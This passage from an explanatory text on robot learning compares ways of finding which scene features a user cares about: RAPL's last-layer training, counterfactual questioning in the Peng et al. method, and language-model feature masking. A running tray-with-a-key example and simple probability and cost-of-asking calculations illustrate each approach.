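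RAPL would learn about the key only if the rankings include trays with and without it. Suppose the robot picks videos at random and 5% of them lack the key. Two videos differ in the key 9.5% of the time, so the chance that none of 20 comparisons involves it is 0.905²⁰, or about 14%. Even when a comparison does involve the key, the videos probably differ in other ways that could explain the answer. Tian and colleagues partly avoided this in simulation by choosing videos whose rewards were spread evenly from low to high, which they could do because they knew the true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can build some of the comparisons from counterfactual pairs.

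In the simulations, RAPL changed only the encoder's last layer, a linear map that outputs 32 numbers. Training that layer can amplify a feature that reaches it, but can't recover one that earlier layers have dropped. If the last layer receives the same input for trays with and without a key, then d(i, j) = d(i, k) whenever j and k differ only in the key, and the predicted probability stays at 50% however many times the person answers. Predictions that stay at 50% after training therefore suggest that the encoder needs repair. This test can miss the problem, though, because training might fit the answers using something that accompanied the key in the videos, such as a shadow.

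Leaving the earlier layers unchanged makes the adjustment easy to reverse. If one person cares about shape and another about colour, each can have their own last layer on the same encoder.

### Asking whether a substitute would do

Another approach is to change one property and ask the person about it directly. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu et al., 2023) presents a four-step method for doing this when a robot fails in a new setting. For example, a robot that has learned to fetch ceramic mugs may crash when asked for a glass one.

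1. The person watches the failure and demonstrates the right behaviour once.
2. A program edits properties of the scene from a known list, such as an object's colour or shape, and looks for the smallest set of edits that makes the robot act as the person did.
3. The person sees the result (here, the robot fetching a ceramic mug) and says whether the edited property matters for the task.
4. If it doesn't matter, the program makes copies of the demonstration with that property varied and trains the robot on them.

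People struggle to diagnose a robot's failures on their own. In a pilot study, five people saw only the failed behaviour, and none did better than chance at identifying the properties that mattered. In the main study, 20 people each judged 12 failures. Seeing an edited version in which the robot succeeded made them significantly more accurate at naming the property responsible. The gain was largest in the most complex setting, which had 29 shapes and 81 colours.

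Some participants had a specific task, such as going to the blue object, and saw the robot succeed with a substitute, such as a red one. They correctly rejected the substitute 79% of the time. They answered differently when the task didn't specify a colour, so they weren't simply rejecting every change. But the researchers had told them what the task was, so the result may not apply to people judging their own, less explicit wishes.

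The 21% of answers that are wrong can create over-invariance, because the fourth step trains the robot to ignore whatever the person says is irrelevant. If ten features matter and each has an independent 21% chance of being called irrelevant, the chance of keeping all ten is 0.79¹⁰, or about 9%. If the robot ignores a feature only after the person has called it irrelevant twice, the chance rises to about 64%. The real gain would be smaller, because a person's two answers are unlikely to be fully independent.

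For the tray, a designer can edit the goal image itself and ask about each version.

| Question | Answer | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Would a light mug do? | Yes | Ignore the mug's shade |
| Would it do in a brighter room? | Yes | Ignore the lamp |
| Would it do with the mug 5 pixels further right? | No | Set a tolerance below 5 pixels |
| Would it do without the key? | No | Require a key |
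| Would a different key do? | No | Tell this key from others |

The last answer shows a requirement missing from the original list. Meeting it may also need a better camera, because two keys that each cover nine pixels could look the same.

Finding out whether a feature matters takes one question. Finding how much change in a feature the person will accept takes a few more. If the mug can move up to 40 pixels to the right, halving the remaining range with each question finds the largest acceptable shift in at most six questions.

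Questions about one change at a time can miss a requirement that involves two objects. Suppose the goal image shows a tray with a key and a door card, and the person needs at least one of them to get back in. They would accept a tray missing only the key or only the card. A robot that treated these answers separately would conclude that neither object matters and accept a tray with neither. So before the robot starts to ignore several features, it should show the person a tray with all of them changed at once.

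The most useful questions to ask the person are about changes that hardly move the embedding, since the robot would accept the changed scenes as the goal. The designer can generate many edited goal images, keep those whose embeddings are within ε of the original's, and ask first about the changes most likely to happen.

Peng and colleagues' own method would start from the robot's behaviour and look for an edited scene in which the robot fetches the key, perhaps one with a larger or brighter key. If no edit worked, that would suggest the program's list of properties did not include the cause. The search also assumes software can edit every listed property realistically. Peng and colleagues tried the possible edits one after another, using privileged information about the order in which to change the objects, and they say this may not be practical elsewhere. They also allowed only two kinds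 of answer, that one value is acceptable or that all are, though a person might accept blue and green but not red.

### Letting a language model choose the features

A language model can answer some of the questions in the person's place. In language-guided state abstraction, the model uses the person's instruction to select the relevant features of the scene, and the system hides the rest before the robot learns the task. The person only needs to give an instruction, and the model supplies common knowledge about what such tasks involve.

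In the tray example, the result depends on how the request is worded. Given "put my mug and key on the tray", a language model would probably keep both objects. Given "get the tray ready for when I leave", it might infer that people need keys and keep the key, or it might keep only the mug because it associates mugs with trays. If it keeps only the mug, the key is removed before the image reaches the encoder.

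Masking everything except the named objects is a choice to make the representation invariant to everything else. Suppose the tray could also hold a pen, a letter and a pair of glasses. Each can be present or absent, so masking them merges 2³ = 8 combinations into one scene. That is right if these objects don't matter, but it also means the robot would accept a tray on which the letter lies under a leaking mug. The re-rendered reward in the drawer experiments had the same weakness.

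Masking also can't isolate every feature. A mask that keeps the mug also keeps its shade, and the lamp still changes the brightness of the mug's pixels. The language model's choice can therefore serve as a first draft of the list, which the person can check by looking at the masked goal image. If the key is missing from that image, most people who need one will probably notice.

### How much to ask, and what nobody thinks to mention

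Asking a question takes the person's time, so it is worthwhile only if the answer saves more time on average. Suppose the robot will prepare the tray 100 times, the key will be missing in 5% of attempts, and each missing key will delay the person by ten minutes. If the key matters and the robot ignores it, the person will lose 50 minutes in total. A ten-second question is therefore worth asking if there is more than about a 0.3% chance that the key matters. If a pen's colour changes in one attempt in 1,000 and each change would delay the person by one minute, the expected loss over 100 attempts is six seconds, so the question is not worth asking even if the colour certainly matters. This calculation leaves out rare but serious harm, which is worth asking about even when it is very unlikely.

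These methods all have trouble with a feature that doesn't appear in anyone's list, edits or videos. The person may not mention the key because it seems too obvious, or because they have always put it on the tray themselves. Bobu and colleagues point to methods that detect when the features the robot knows about can't explain a person's behaviour. If the person keeps changing trays that the robot has reported as finished, and no weighting of the known features explains the changes, the robot is probably missing a feature.

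Each correction also gives the designer a nearly perfect counterfactual pair. The camera records the tray when the robot reports success and again after the person has added the key, usually within minutes and in the same light. If the two embeddings are closer together than ε, the robot has found a collision without anyone listing the feature first. Someone still has to confirm what changed, since the person may also have moved the mug while adding the key. The robot also learns about the mistake only after making it.
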